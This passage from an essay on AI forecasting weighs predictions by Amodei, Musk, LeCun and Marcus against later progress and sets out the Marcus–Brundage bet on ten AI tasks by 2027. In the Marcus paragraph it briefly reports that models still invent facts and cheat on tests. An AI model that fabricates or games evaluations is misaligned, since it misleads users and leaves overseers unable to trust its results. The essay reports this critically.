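Amodei's prediction set a deadline of September 2025, which makes its failure clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's own merged code in May 2026. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic still fell short of the predicted figure, though it had come much closer than most people would have guessed in March 2025.

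Musk's prediction was wrong under any reasonable reading, since no model in 2025 could do everything the most capable person could. He added that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, which nobody can judge yet.

LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, because he believed no text explains this. Language models were soon answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. Later models' answers are weak evidence about what text alone can teach, because those models may have read about LeCun's example and many also train on images. But they can also answer many similar questions that nobody has discussed in print. LeCun's wider claim, that language models understand the physical world too poorly to plan in it, doesn't depend on this example.

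Marcus made his prediction in an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that larger models would stop getting much better, GPT-4 proved him wrong within about a year. His argument that bigger models had become more fluent but not more trustworthy has held up better, since models still invent facts and cheat on tests. The essay's text is easier to defend than its title because it said "may" and gave no date.

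Like Marcus, experts have made forecasts that greatly underestimated AI. According to VentureBeat, researchers in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, though the forecast is arguably still open if the question required AI to work without a mathematician. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave only about a 2 per cent chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and experts about 9 per cent.

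Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests treating anything they promised within six months as likely to take six to 18 months. He is not a neutral judge, because he has argued for years that AGI may come soon, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

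If Todd is right, having a stake has recently biased forecasts by months rather than decades. His rule may not hold for AGI, though, because it comes from short-range forecasts of measurable things. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that in the 1990s he and other speech researchers kept promising natural conversation with machines in "a few years". Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty years and a completely different technology.

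Forecasters can also err in both directions within a short time. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was less than four hours. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's figures imply about 1.7.

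### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, turned their disagreement into a bet. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by then:

- follow the plot of a new film and summarise it without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
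- write engaging short biographies without obvious errors
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

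AI has to write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice: 2,000 dollars if Marcus loses and 20,000 dollars if Brundage loses. Purely as a gamble, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91 per cent, though he may have accepted poor odds because the money goes to charity.

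The bet is still open. Marcus credited GPT-6 Astra with one or two of the tasks, but he is a party to the bet, and others might credit it with more. ARC-AGI-3 suggests the video-game task is within reach, but its games are far smaller than most commercial ones. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows great skill with proofs in Lean, but it produced code that people have to turn into readable mathematics, whereas the bet requires turning readable mathematics into code.

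Even if AI completes the other seven tasks, Brundage will still need it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Critics still find AI's prose weak, so a discovery looks like his best chance. A result like the Riemann proof probably wouldn't count, because the AI needed Alpöge's guidance.
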